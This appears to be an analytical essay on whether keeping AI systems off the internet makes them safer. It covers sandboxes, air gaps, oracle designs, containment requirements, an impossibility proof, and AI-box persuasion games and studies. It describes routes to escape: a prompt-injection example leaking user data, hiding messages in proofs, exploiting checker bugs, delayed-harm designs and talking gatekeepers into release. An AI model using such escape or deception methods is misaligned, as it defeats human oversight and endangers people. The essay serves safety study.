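# Is an AI without internet access safer than a connected one?

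## What isolation means and what each side claims

Researchers have long proposed keeping powerful AI systems disconnected from the internet, reasoning that an AI that cannot reach the world cannot harm it, whatever its aims. They often call this "boxing". The Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing*, a short entry on a website for AI safety research, lists two difficulties: stopping the AI from interacting with the world, and stopping it from persuading its operators to let it out. Critics add that a boxed AI is less useful, and that people and the AI learn less about each other.

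The proposal has become a practical matter now that many AI models work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps by using tools and running code. In 2026, models reached the internet from test environments that were meant to keep them offline. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported security experts' view that ordinary network restrictions may no longer contain the models most skilled at hacking. That October, the AI company OpenAI said it would end internet access during the training of its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* applies the same restriction to evaluations, which developers usually run before release to test what a model can do or how it behaves. Customers use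 the released models in different settings.

An AI is isolated when the people who run it deliberately keep it off the internet, and connected when it can reach the internet, either directly or through a tool such as web search. Containment is a broader term that covers all measures limiting what an AI can reach or affect. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), an early paper on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities), lists two goals for containment, which are to prevent the AI from tampering with its surroundings without authorisation and to keep testers' observations of it reliable. The second goal matters even if the AI harms nothing outside the test, because testers can't trust the results if the AI can alter the record.

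### Degrees of isolation

The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, which means that a computer or network has no physical or wireless connection to any other network. A laptop with its wireless card removed and no network cable plugged in is air-gapped. Files reach it only when someone carries them over, typically on a USB stick. Flinders and Smalley, in IBM's explainer *What is an air gap?*, count this as a weak point because the stick can bring a virus in or take data out. Administrators also have to install updates by hand, and a busy one may let the software fall out of date. The explainer also uses the term "logical air gap" for a separation that software makes between machines that remain connected. This is a weaker form of isolation and not an air gap in the strict sense.

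One-way data transfer is a looser form of isolation. NIST's *Data Diode*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines a data diode as a device that allows data to travel in only one direction. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* defines a version whose hardware is physically unable to send anything back to the network the data came from. Depending on its direction, the device can either let an AI read new information without sending anything out, or release the AI's answers without giving outsiders a path for commands.

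Many isolated systems have a permitted link, a connection that operators deliberately leave open, for example to install software. Such a link can quickly come to include many sites. According to OpenAI's manual page *Agent internet access*, cloud tasks in its coding agent Codex have no internet access by default after setup, but a user can approve particular sites. One ready-made list includes about 70 sites, mostly for downloading software, and some, such as GitHub, host material that almost anyone can post. The user can also limit the agent to requests that fetch data rather than send it, but a fetch request can still leak a secret by including it in the requested address.

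A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep an AI's actions from affecting anything outside it. Web browsers use sandboxes too, so code from a web page runs on the reader's computer, which is online, but cannot freely open the reader's files. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that limits both the folders the agent can change and the servers it can contact. Both limits are needed because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's secret keys, and one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and reach the network. A separate program outside the sandbox checks each server the agent tries to contact. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut the agent's requests for permission by 84%, so a barrier can sometimes make an agent more useful by making users willing to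 let it work unsupervised. OpenAI likewise turns off network access by default for its agent, Codex, when it runs on a user's own computer. In both products, the barrier is software on a machine that may be online, and one flaw in that software may be enough to let the agent through.

The least isolated systems, such as a chatbot that searches the web for a recipe or Codex with every site approved, have open internet access.

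### A network, people and knowledge

Arguments about isolation often fail to distinguish network access from contact with people and knowledge of the world. Disconnecting an AI removes only the network access. A language model learns from an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. On an air-gapped laptop it still has what it learned about people, computers and hacking, and its owner can talk to it all day. An agent that browses the web overnight with nobody watching has network access and knowledge but little contact with people. A chess program that learned only by playing against itself has no knowledge of the world, even if its computer is online.

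Isolation would make an AI understand people less well only if it began before training ended, lasted until the AI's knowledge went stale, or cut the AI off from people as well as the network. *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, a speculative essay, argues that training data and training procedure shape a sufficiently capable AI more than its hardware and learning algorithm do, so an AI with something like a human childhood need not turn out alien. If that is right, depriving an AI of people could harm its understanding of them far more than depriving it of a network, but the essay rests on a thought experiment. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that an AI could also learn the current limits of human technology from libraries, the internet or human experts, which would help it devise means of escape that nobody would detect.

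### Danger in two directions

The usual worry is that the AI will break into other computers, copy itself or manipulate people. But outsiders could also steal the trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and run the model without any isolation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example safety argument for an AI that is capable of serious harm but restricted from causing it. One of the argument's assumptions is that nobody will steal the weights.

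Outsiders can also hijack a connected AI with text. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks Codex to fix a problem described on a public web page, where an attacker has added an instruction to run a command. The agent runs the command, which sends some of the user's private data to the attacker's server. This attack needs traffic in both directions, because the attacker's text has to get in before the data can get out. Such attacks are particularly hard to defend against, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), because they arrive in outside content that neither the user nor the developer controls. An air gap obstructs both these attacks and theft over a network, but not theft by an employee with a USB stick.

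### The two arguments

The argument for isolation runs as follows.

1. A capable AI may be misaligned, acting on aims, or in ways, that its developers and users did not intend, and nobody can yet rule this out by testing.
2. An AI can do serious harm only through some channel to the world.
3. Isolation closes most channels, and people can watch the ones that remain.
4. The same barrier hinders outsiders who would steal or hijack the AI.
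5. An isolated AI can still do enough useful work to be worth running.

Therefore an AI is safer isolated than connected, at a bearable cost.

The argument against has its own premises.

6. Any channel that makes an AI useful is also a channel for harm.
7. Isolation fails in practice, through flawed software, mistaken settings or people who give way, and it fails more often as the AI's capability (what it can do when it tries) increases.
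8. Isolation makes an AI less useful, so competing developers will not keep it up.
9. An isolated AI may understand people less well, and so be likelier to harm them.
10. People who meet an AI only in isolation learn less about it, and its faults go unnoticed.

Therefore isolation protects less than it promises, and may even raise the risk.

Some of the evidence supports both sides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that pre-release tests often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use, and that models now regularly recognize test prompts as tests. This test awareness is a reason to keep an untrusted model behind a barrier (premise 1), and equally a reason to doubt what people learn about it there (premise 10).

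*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a study of how a developer might justify the claim that an AI is safe, states premises 2 and 3 more exactly. It says an argument from isolation has to establish that the AI can influence the world only through a small number of intended channels, and that it cannot bring about an unacceptable outcome through them. The study rates this kind of argument strong on practicality and on the most assurance it could give, but weak on scalability, meaning how well it would hold for much more capable systems.

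Premise 6 is an objection to the second of those requirements. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that an AI under a dozen metres of concrete would be safe but says it would be useless. It then describes a hypothetical AI that may talk only to one person, Alice, who wants new technology from it. Alice is a gatekeeper, a person who decides what passes between an isolated AI and the world. To get the technology, she must carry out many steps that she does not understand, so the AI can act in the world through her without having to trick her into releasing it.

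The example is persuasive for inventions that nobody can check, but less so for answers that people can verify without trusting the source, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check line by line. It therefore matters a good deal how wide a channel must be to be useful. Supporters of an oracle, an AI confined to answering questions, expect a narrow channel to be enough.

The record on premise 8 is mixed. The same page says that AI companies are making every effort to connect their models, which is largely true of products. It also says that models have no internet access during training, which cannot have been true of OpenAI if the company ended such access in October 2026. Competition had evidently pushed OpenAI towards connection even in training, and the company returned to isolation after a series of incidents. Isolation may therefore be easier to sustain in the laboratory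 than in products.

Many supporters of containment make only limited claims for it. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) presents it as a tool for testing and developing AIs that have other, more robust safety properties, and says it is not a long-term solution. Someone can accept this and still believe that isolation will fail against a sufficiently capable AI.

### A simple model of the risk

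A little arithmetic shows how the premises bear on one another. Let p be the chance, over some fixed period, that an AI attempts serious harm, and q the chance that an attempt, once made, reaches the world. If every successful attempt does equal damage, then

risk = p × q.

This condenses the account in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which says that humans can lose control of an AI only if it has sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Propensity corresponds to p. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as a matter of how often and why AI systems use capabilities that undermine control. Capability and opportunity together set q. Isolation lowers q by reducing the opportunity, but a more capable AI may find a way out and raise q again. Isolation may also raise p,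 if the AI understands people less or its developers fail to notice and correct its faults.

The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real system.

| Case | p | q | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Isolated | 3% | 20% | 0.6% |
| Isolated, more capable AI | 3% | 70% | 2.1% |

In the second row, isolation cuts the risk by two-thirds even though it makes an attempt 50% more likely. With p at 3%, isolation lowers the risk only while q is below 60%. In the third row q is higher than that, so the isolated AI is riskier. That row compares a stronger isolated AI with a weaker connected one, but the result holds when both are equally strong. If the stronger AI were connected, had a p of 2%, and succeeded at every attempt, its risk would be 2.0%, still slightly below the isolated AI's 2.1%.

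If p had stayed at 2% in isolation, the third row would be 1.4%, and isolation would still be the safer choice. Leaks and useful channels can reduce the benefit of isolation to zero, but they cannot make it negative, because even a leaky barrier lets through no more than having no barrier at all. In this model, isolation can therefore backfire only by raising p. Premises 9 and 10 give two ways that could happen. A third is complacency, if a developer who trusts the barrier runs an AI that it would otherwise have judged too dangerous.

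The model omits several factors. A connection can also raise p, because a hijacked agent may attempt harm even if its own aims are not misaligned. An AI that sees no way out may wait, so a low p in isolation is weak evidence of how it would behave after release. The model also omits theft of the weights. Small risks accumulate, so a 0.6% risk in each of ten independent periods gives a total risk of nearly 6%. The amount of damage also varies. An isolated AI on a power station's internal network might do more harm without reaching the internet than a connected chatbot could do with it, so a fuller model would multiply each risk by the expected damage.

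An isolated AI also does less good, because it cannot look up current information or install the software a task requires. This loss can also affect safety. If a careful developer isolates its AI and a reckless competitor does not, the competitor's AI may be the more capable and widely used one.

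## The proposal to build an AI that only answers questions

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. People read its answers, decide what to do, and take any action themselves. Supporters of the design try to limit the AI's communication with the outside world as much as possible while still getting useful answers.

By the early 1990s Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine a superhuman AI, physically or with built-in rules, then examine its results and use them safely. Vinge (1993) described and rejected this proposal in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

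### Advice from a faster mind

Vinge imagined a prisoner confined to a house, with only a thin data link to jailers outside who think a million times more slowly. One hour for the jailers gives the prisoner about 114 years to think. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. For example, the jailers might ask for a cure for a disease and get back a plan for a laboratory whose equipment happens to need a network connection.

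To escape, the prisoner needs information about the jailers as well as time to think, and the argument considers only the time. The information arrives at the jailers' speed. If they send one message an hour, the prisoner has a century to prepare each reply but still has to wait for their next message to find out which guesses about them were right. How much this matters depends on how much information the AI started with, and a model trained on a large part of the web has a great deal of information about people before the first message arrives. The jailers control the computer, so they can also slow the prisoner down, but they would then lose the speed that made the AI worth consulting.

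Vinge worried more about a mind superior to ours than about one that was merely faster. He called a fast but otherwise human-like mind "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would produce a human insight. A truly superior mind might differ from ours as ours differs from a dog's. He was also sceptical of built-in rules, arguing that rules strict enough to be safe would make an AI clearly less able than unrestricted ones, and that human competition would then favour the dangerous models.

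### A sealed world to watch

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter arrangement, in which nobody asks the AI anything. Developers would create the AI inside a simulated world and observe its behavior before deciding whether to give it access to the real world. Chalmers called the ideal version "leakproof".

Leaks can run in both directions. To stop outward leaks, the developers would write the laws of the simulated world so that no action inside it would let the AI out. Inward leaks are harder to prevent. An AI that has read human texts can work out much of human psychology and then behave in ways that lead its watchers to release it, even if it never talks to them. Chalmers therefore wanted the AI to have no conversation with its watchers and no information about people. He also wanted the simulated world to have as few quirks as possible, since they might reveal that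 it had a designer.

He then argued that a perfectly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI is of no use or interest unless it affects people, and merely observing it lets information out. He also thought that an AI far beyond human intelligence would almost certainly escape if it wanted to. He still recommended imperfect confinement for early systems, because it would probably give people time at first to study an AI that had no control over the world. If its character seemed good, they could remove the barriers in stages, beginning with limited communication.

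Large language models fail his condition on information because they learn from human writing. Developers can withhold some subjects, but they can hardly hide the existence of people. Meeting the condition would also make an AI less useful. An AI that has never heard of human bodies can't help with human diseases, so the sealed world provides little besides evidence about the AI's character.

### From watching to asking

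Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then colleagues at Oxford, published the fullest early analysis of oracle AI in 2012. Their oracle may know a lot about the world, but it does nothing except answer people's questions. They concluded that such an AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous.

Part of the danger is that answers change the world, including the oracle's own situation. Suppose developers reward an oracle for accurate forecasts, and someone asks whether a bank will fail. If the bank's customers will hear the answer, a "yes" may start a run that makes the bank fail. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that an oracle would also have an incentive to get more computing power and to influence which questions people ask it, since it would answer easy ones more accurately. An AI can have these incentives without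 any ill will towards people.

In 2012, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested that an AI might answer only yes or no. Each answer would carry a single bit of information, which leaves little room for manipulation. But forty such answers can convey any one of about a trillion messages, so the restriction works only if people also limit how many questions they ask and choose the questions themselves. Bostrom suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. He expected this to help only slightly, and it would not help at all if the oracles shared a flaw.

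Armstrong later worked on the counterfactual oracle, a design meant to remove the AI's motive to manipulate its readers. A random process hides a small share of the oracle's answers from everyone, and a machine later scores those answers against what happened. The oracle earns reward only for the hidden answers, so its best policy is to give the answer that would be accurate if nobody read it, and it gains nothing by influencing readers. The method works for questions whose answers will become known anyway, such as next month's wheat price. It doesn't work for a request to design a new kind of engine, because nobody will build the engine if the design stays hidden, so the machine will have no result to score it against. The method also assumes that the AI is trying to maximize only the reward for the current answer, which may not be true of a misaligned AI.

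Russell wrote in 2019 that if people knew superintelligence was only a decade away, they should build an oracle with no internet access and tightly constrained answers instead of a general-purpose agent, though developers have since built agents.

### What the container has to do

An oracle runs on a computer, so restricting it to answering questions is an engineering problem. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical AI that tries to get the highest possible score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code. A capable AI could use those bugs to set its score to the largest number the game can store. It might then look for bugs in the software that runs the game, to raise its score further. If it ended up running code on an ordinary server, it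 would have broken out of two restricted environments and gained an enormously higher score each time, although nobody gave it the aim of escaping.

They list six requirements for a container:

- It blocks every unintended channel. Internet access is the obvious one, but an AI might also send radio signals by varying its computations, or read deleted files left on a disk.
- It keeps the AI from altering the logs that people use to study it.
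- It has tripwires, automatic checks that shut the AI down if it misbehaves, and the AI can neither remove them nor examine them in detail.
- It lets people repeat a run with the same inputs and get the same result.
- It lets them restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards.
- It prevents tests on the same hardware from communicating with one another.

An air gap reduces the number of channels and does little for the other five requirements. No software available in 2016 met all six.

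Babcock and colleagues also sort containment into light, medium and heavy by how much it burdens the developers. Allowing the AI only a few multiple-choice answers counts as heavy, since it would work but would severely reduce the AI's usefulness. They write that people should not hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AI past some level of intelligence, and that at a still higher level people should be wary even of its log files. People could therefore communicate less with the AI safely as its answers became more valuable. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* adds the practical concern that a researcher who finds the container too awkward will disable something essential to get on with the work.

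### Safe but useless

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* that an AI that cannot affect the world is safe but useless, and that people lose the safety once they put it to use. In their hypothetical, Alice is the only person allowed to talk to the AI, and she can obey every rule of the box while still acting for it in the outside world. They think inspecting the AI's inventions before using them would work about as well as inspecting a machine from an advanced alien race that had a strong incentive to trick people.

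The dilemma is strong, but it treats effect on the world as a single quantity, so that more usefulness always means less safety. How much of the effect the AI gets to choose matters more. If Alice asks for a bridge design and builds whatever comes back, the AI has chosen nearly everything about the bridge. If she asks for the prime factors of 8,051 and it answers 83 and 97, she can check the answer by multiplying them, and no other answer would pass, so the AI has chosen almost nothing.

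The AI's level of capability also matters. Human engineers could review most designs from a human-level AI, as they review one another's. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about machines built for feats that no human can manage. The alien comparison applies to most inventions by such machines, but much less to problems whose solutions are hard to find and easy to check.

### Answers that need no trust

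People can rely on an answer from an untrusted source if they can test it using only the question and the answer, and no wrong answer can pass the test. Computer-checked mathematics comes closest to this. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a proof is detailed enough for a small program called the kernel to check each step against fixed rules of logic. People still need to write, or at least read, the statement of the theorem, but they don't have to read the proof.

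A recent example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof produced with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about eight years to read at five seconds a line, eight hours a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it by computer, along with a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

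None of those checks depended on Claude's honesty or aims. If a hostile AI on an air-gapped machine had produced the same file, and someone had carried it out on a USB stick, the kernel would have returned the same result. An isolated AI could therefore be extremely useful for this kind of work, and the claim that a useful AI is never safe looks too broad.

However, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. That kind of guidance needs a two-way conversation, which no kernel checks. Alpöge was not testing whether an AI could do valuable work in isolation, and an oracle given only the statement to prove might have failed.

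Even when a proof is correct, people have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because the kernel confirms only that the proof establishes that statement. A hostile author might also exploit a bug in the checking software, much as Babcock and colleagues fear an AI could attack an image viewer through a picture. Independent checkers reduce that risk. A very long proof could also hide messages in its choice of names or the order of its steps. People who care only whether the theorem is true can let a machine check the file and then delete it, so that they receive a single bit of information, whether the proof passed. Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true, so they would have to read some of the proof.

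A correct answer can still be harmful. The factors of a large number might be the key to someone's encrypted messages, and multiplying them to check the answer does not protect the owner.

Most of what people want from a powerful AI is much harder to check than a proof.

| Output | What people can check | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Factors of a number | The whole answer, by multiplying | Nothing about its correctness |
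| A proof in Lean | Every step, by machine | That the formal statement says what they meant |
| Software with a formal specification | That the code meets the specification | That the specification leaves out nothing important |
| A drug | Its effects in the trials they run | Later effects, and any that nobody measured |
| A machine design | Its performance in tests | Its behaviour in conditions they did not test |
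| Advice | Some of the facts behind it | That following it will turn out well |

Drug trials work tolerably well today partly because a molecule that causes harm ten years later does so by accident. A misaligned AI that knew how long trials last could design a molecule to cause harm after they ended. It could also design a machine that behaves well on the test bench and differently once thousands of copies are in use. Testing also lets the AI's output affect the world, since people have to make the drug and take it.

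Advice is harder still to check. There is no specification for a good foreign policy or a good marriage, and often the only way to find out whether advice was sound is to follow it. It helps that people can ask the AI for its reasons and check those they understand, but the AI can still mislead them by choosing which true facts to mention. The example of Alice therefore still applies to drugs, machine designs and advice, and these include the cures and new technologies for which many people want such an AI.

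### Is containment mathematically impossible?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can correctly predict, for every AI, whether running it would do harm. Such a program would be useful if people couldn't check an AI's outputs one at a time. The proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

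The proof proceeds by contradiction.

1. Suppose that a procedure Harm(R, D) exists. For any program R and any input D, it always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running R on D will harm people.
2. Take any program T with any input I. Build a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then, if T stops, carries out an action that harms people.
3. Running T harms nobody by itself, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops.
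4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether T stops.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

For example, T could be a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in order and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. To judge whether the combined program is dangerous, Harm would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, the 1742 claim that no such number exists.

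The proof is sound, but people dispute what it covers. A procedure that cannot work for every program may still work for the one somebody wants to run. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies risks to human survival, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone can predict what it will do. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but he grants that they can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code.

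Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, so predicting the machine means predicting arbitrary programs. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that even a machine able to run them would have reasons for choosing some over others. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but that does not make people unpredictable. CSER's argument seems stronger, because an ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, so Alfonseca and colleagues' reasoning would make laptops uncontainable too. Alfonseca and colleagues also observe that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app will not start a nuclear war.

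CSER claims only that the theorem is not what makes real AI systems hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might work in practice, with an error rate that people could make as small as they liked but never zero. Yampolskiy would call that insufficient, because he holds that partial safety is no safety where human survival is at stake. But every other protection against disaster can also fail, and people still have reason to prefer a smaller chance of failure to a larger one.

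The definition of "containable" matters most for the question of isolation. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise. The strategy therefore has to distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones. An air gap blocks both, so it requires no prediction of what the program will do. Someone can check whether a computer has a network card by opening the case. The proof even assumes successful isolation in step 3, where T harms nobody because, as Alfonseca and colleagues put it, a Turing machine is isolated from the external world.

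The theorem is therefore closer to a mathematical version of the "safe but useless" dilemma than to a proof that containment fails. It rules out a perfect filter, which would let through everything harmless and nothing harmful. It doesn't rule out a filter that blocks everything harmful and some harmless things too, such as a rule that nothing leaves the box without a machine-checkable proof that it is safe. Such a rule would block many harmless and useful things, including nearly every drug and piece of advice.

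People can also verify the software that confines an AI, because it is a particular program that engineers can write with verification in mind. CSER cites an operating system that researchers have proved to be correctly implemented. Most containers fall far short of that standard. Babcock and colleagues reported in 2017 that every major sandboxing product they examined had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. A proof about software also holds only if the hardware behaves as its makers describe. Babcock and colleagues cite an attack called RowHammer, in which a program alters parts of a computer's memory that it has no permission to touch, just by running a computation that makes the hardware glitch.

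## Role-plays in which an AI asks to be let out

Even if the software and hardware containing an AI are flawless, the AI may be able to talk the person in charge into letting it out. Since 2002, volunteers have explored this possibility through a game in which a human plays the AI. More recently, researchers have measured how much real AI models change people's minds, and whether a model is more persuasive when it has personal information about the listener. If it is, withholding that information from an AI would make it less able to persuade the person in charge.

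### How the game works

The game began as an answer to people who wanted to seal a future AI in hardware that could communicate only with its programmers. Yudkowsky replied that an AI much more intelligent than humans would persuade someone to release it. When they said they could always refuse, he offered to play the AI himself and to pay them if he failed.

Under the rules Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2002, one person plays an AI and another plays its gatekeeper, and they talk by text for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily agrees to release the AI. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but must keep talking until the time is up. The AI player may lie, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world.

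Some of the rules make the gatekeeper's job harder than it would be in a well-run laboratory. The gatekeeper cannot consult anyone before deciding. The AI player decides the results of any test the gatekeeper carries out, so if the AI hands over a cure for cancer, the player can declare that it works. Other rules make the job easier. The opponent is only human and has a few hours, whereas a real AI might have months. A gatekeeper who accepts a dangerous blueprint or gives the AI a limited internet connection does not lose under the rules, although a real AI might escape by either route. The game therefore ignores the danger that useful outputs can pose and tests only whether someone will deliberately open the box.

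Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree. Yudkowsky (2002) explained in an email headed *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that people who read a transcript would tell themselves they would not have been convinced.

### The record

Yudkowsky won the first two games, in March and July 2002, against Nathan Russell and David McFadzean. He had promised them $10 and $20 if he failed, though a note to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* describes a bet in which the gatekeeper staked $20 and Yudkowsky staked nothing. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won one, lost the next two and then stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

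Bloom and Multicore write in *AI Boxing (Containment)* that Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself. They report that Yudkowsky and Corwin won many games but not all, and give no exact count for Corwin. A player called Tuxedage described two defeats in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* and gave an overall record of three wins and three losses. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch described losing to a housemate called Ra.

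| AI player | Games | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | $10 and $20 | 2 wins |
| Yudkowsky, later | 3 | Thousands of dollars | 1 win, 2 losses |
| Justin Corwin | 26 | Not reported | Many wins, no exact count |
| Tuxedage | 6 | $750 for a win in each of the two games described | 3 wins, 3 losses |
| Ra | 1 | None | 1 win |

These games are good evidence that a person who has firmly decided to refuse can still be persuaded. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to someone of roughly equal ability, but gave in after about four hours. People also seem to judge their own resistance badly. Before one of Tuxedage's games, the gatekeeper, Alexei, put the AI player's chance of winning at 2%, while Tuxedage put it at 90%. Alexei held out, but reported coming close to losing more than once.

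The games are much weaker evidence of how often a gatekeeper would give way. Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The players were volunteers, mostly from a small community interested in AI risk, and none of the games took place under controlled conditions. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample, his three wins would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Gatekeepers who win easily may also never report it, as one reader of Datawitch's post suggested after winning as a gatekeeper.

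The stakes were also small. A gatekeeper who gave in lost some money and perhaps some pride, but knew that no dangerous machine would go free. Some gatekeepers may have wanted the AI to win, to draw attention to the risk, but outsiders cannot tell without transcripts. Yudkowsky did worse when more money was at stake, and Tuxedage lost both of the $750 games, which suggests that gatekeepers with more to lose resist better. But there were very few such games, and Yudkowsky thought his later opponents, unlike his first two, were curious rather than sincerely convinced that they could not be persuaded.

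Even a low success rate could matter. If a gatekeeper had a 1% chance of releasing the AI in each conversation, and the conversations were independent, the chance of at least one release in a hundred conversations would be 63%. Requiring two people to agree would reduce the risk, but by less than multiplying their individual probabilities would suggest if the same argument works on both. Yudkowsky suggested a version with a committee of gatekeepers but did not run it.

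Tuxedage blamed losing to Alexei mainly on misreading Alexei's personality, and Datawitch thought a real AI could read old chat logs and come to know a person as well as Ra did. Both remarks suggest that knowing the gatekeeper helps the AI player. Experiments with real models have tested this more carefully.

### Does it help to know the listener?

Early results suggested that personalizing messages makes them more persuasive. In four studies with 1,788 participants in total, Matz, Teeny and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to the reader's psychological profile were more influential than generic ones (*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, 2024).

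*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) then tested live debates. In the study, 900 people took part in 600 debates of about ten minutes each, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

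The researchers compared each group with people who had debated a human who had no personal information about them. When GPT-4 had the information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 26% to 161%. An 81% rise in the odds would turn a 40% chance into a 55% chance. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 22% higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

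The experiment cannot establish that the personal information caused the gap between 81% and 22%, although the original article credited it. The proper test is a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the information, which the original article miscalculated. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reports that the information raised the odds by 49%, with an interval from a 3% fall to a 128% rise, which is not statistically significant. The 81% figure is still valid as a comparison between GPT-4 with the information and human debaters.

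A much larger study found a real but very small benefit from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers tested three methods of personalisation. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and the other two also used nine further details, such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

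Other factors mattered more. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, and each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Models that made more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, although the most persuasive ones made more false claims. An isolated model keeps nearly all of these advantages, because they come from its training and the information it has about the subject.

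The two studies disagree less since the correction, because the interval in Salvi and colleagues' debates is wide enough to include a small benefit as well as a large one. The formats also differed. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right point for a particular opponent may have mattered more. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, people chatted freely for an average of seven turns, and a model with no personal file could still learn about them from their replies. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a file adds to a conversation, and an AI talking to a gatekeeper could learn about that person from the conversation even without a file.

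*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), which tested AI-written appeals for charity, also found mixed results. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of its two studies. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of reader did worse than generic ones in both. Out-of-date or mistaken information about a gatekeeper could therefore make an AI less persuasive than no information would.

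*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that knowing the listener matters. The researchers asked o3, an OpenAI model, to persuade a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. The listener lacked some facts about the proposals, and which facts would change the choice depended on what the listener valued. In some games the researchers told o3 what the listener knew and valued, while in others o3 had to ask.

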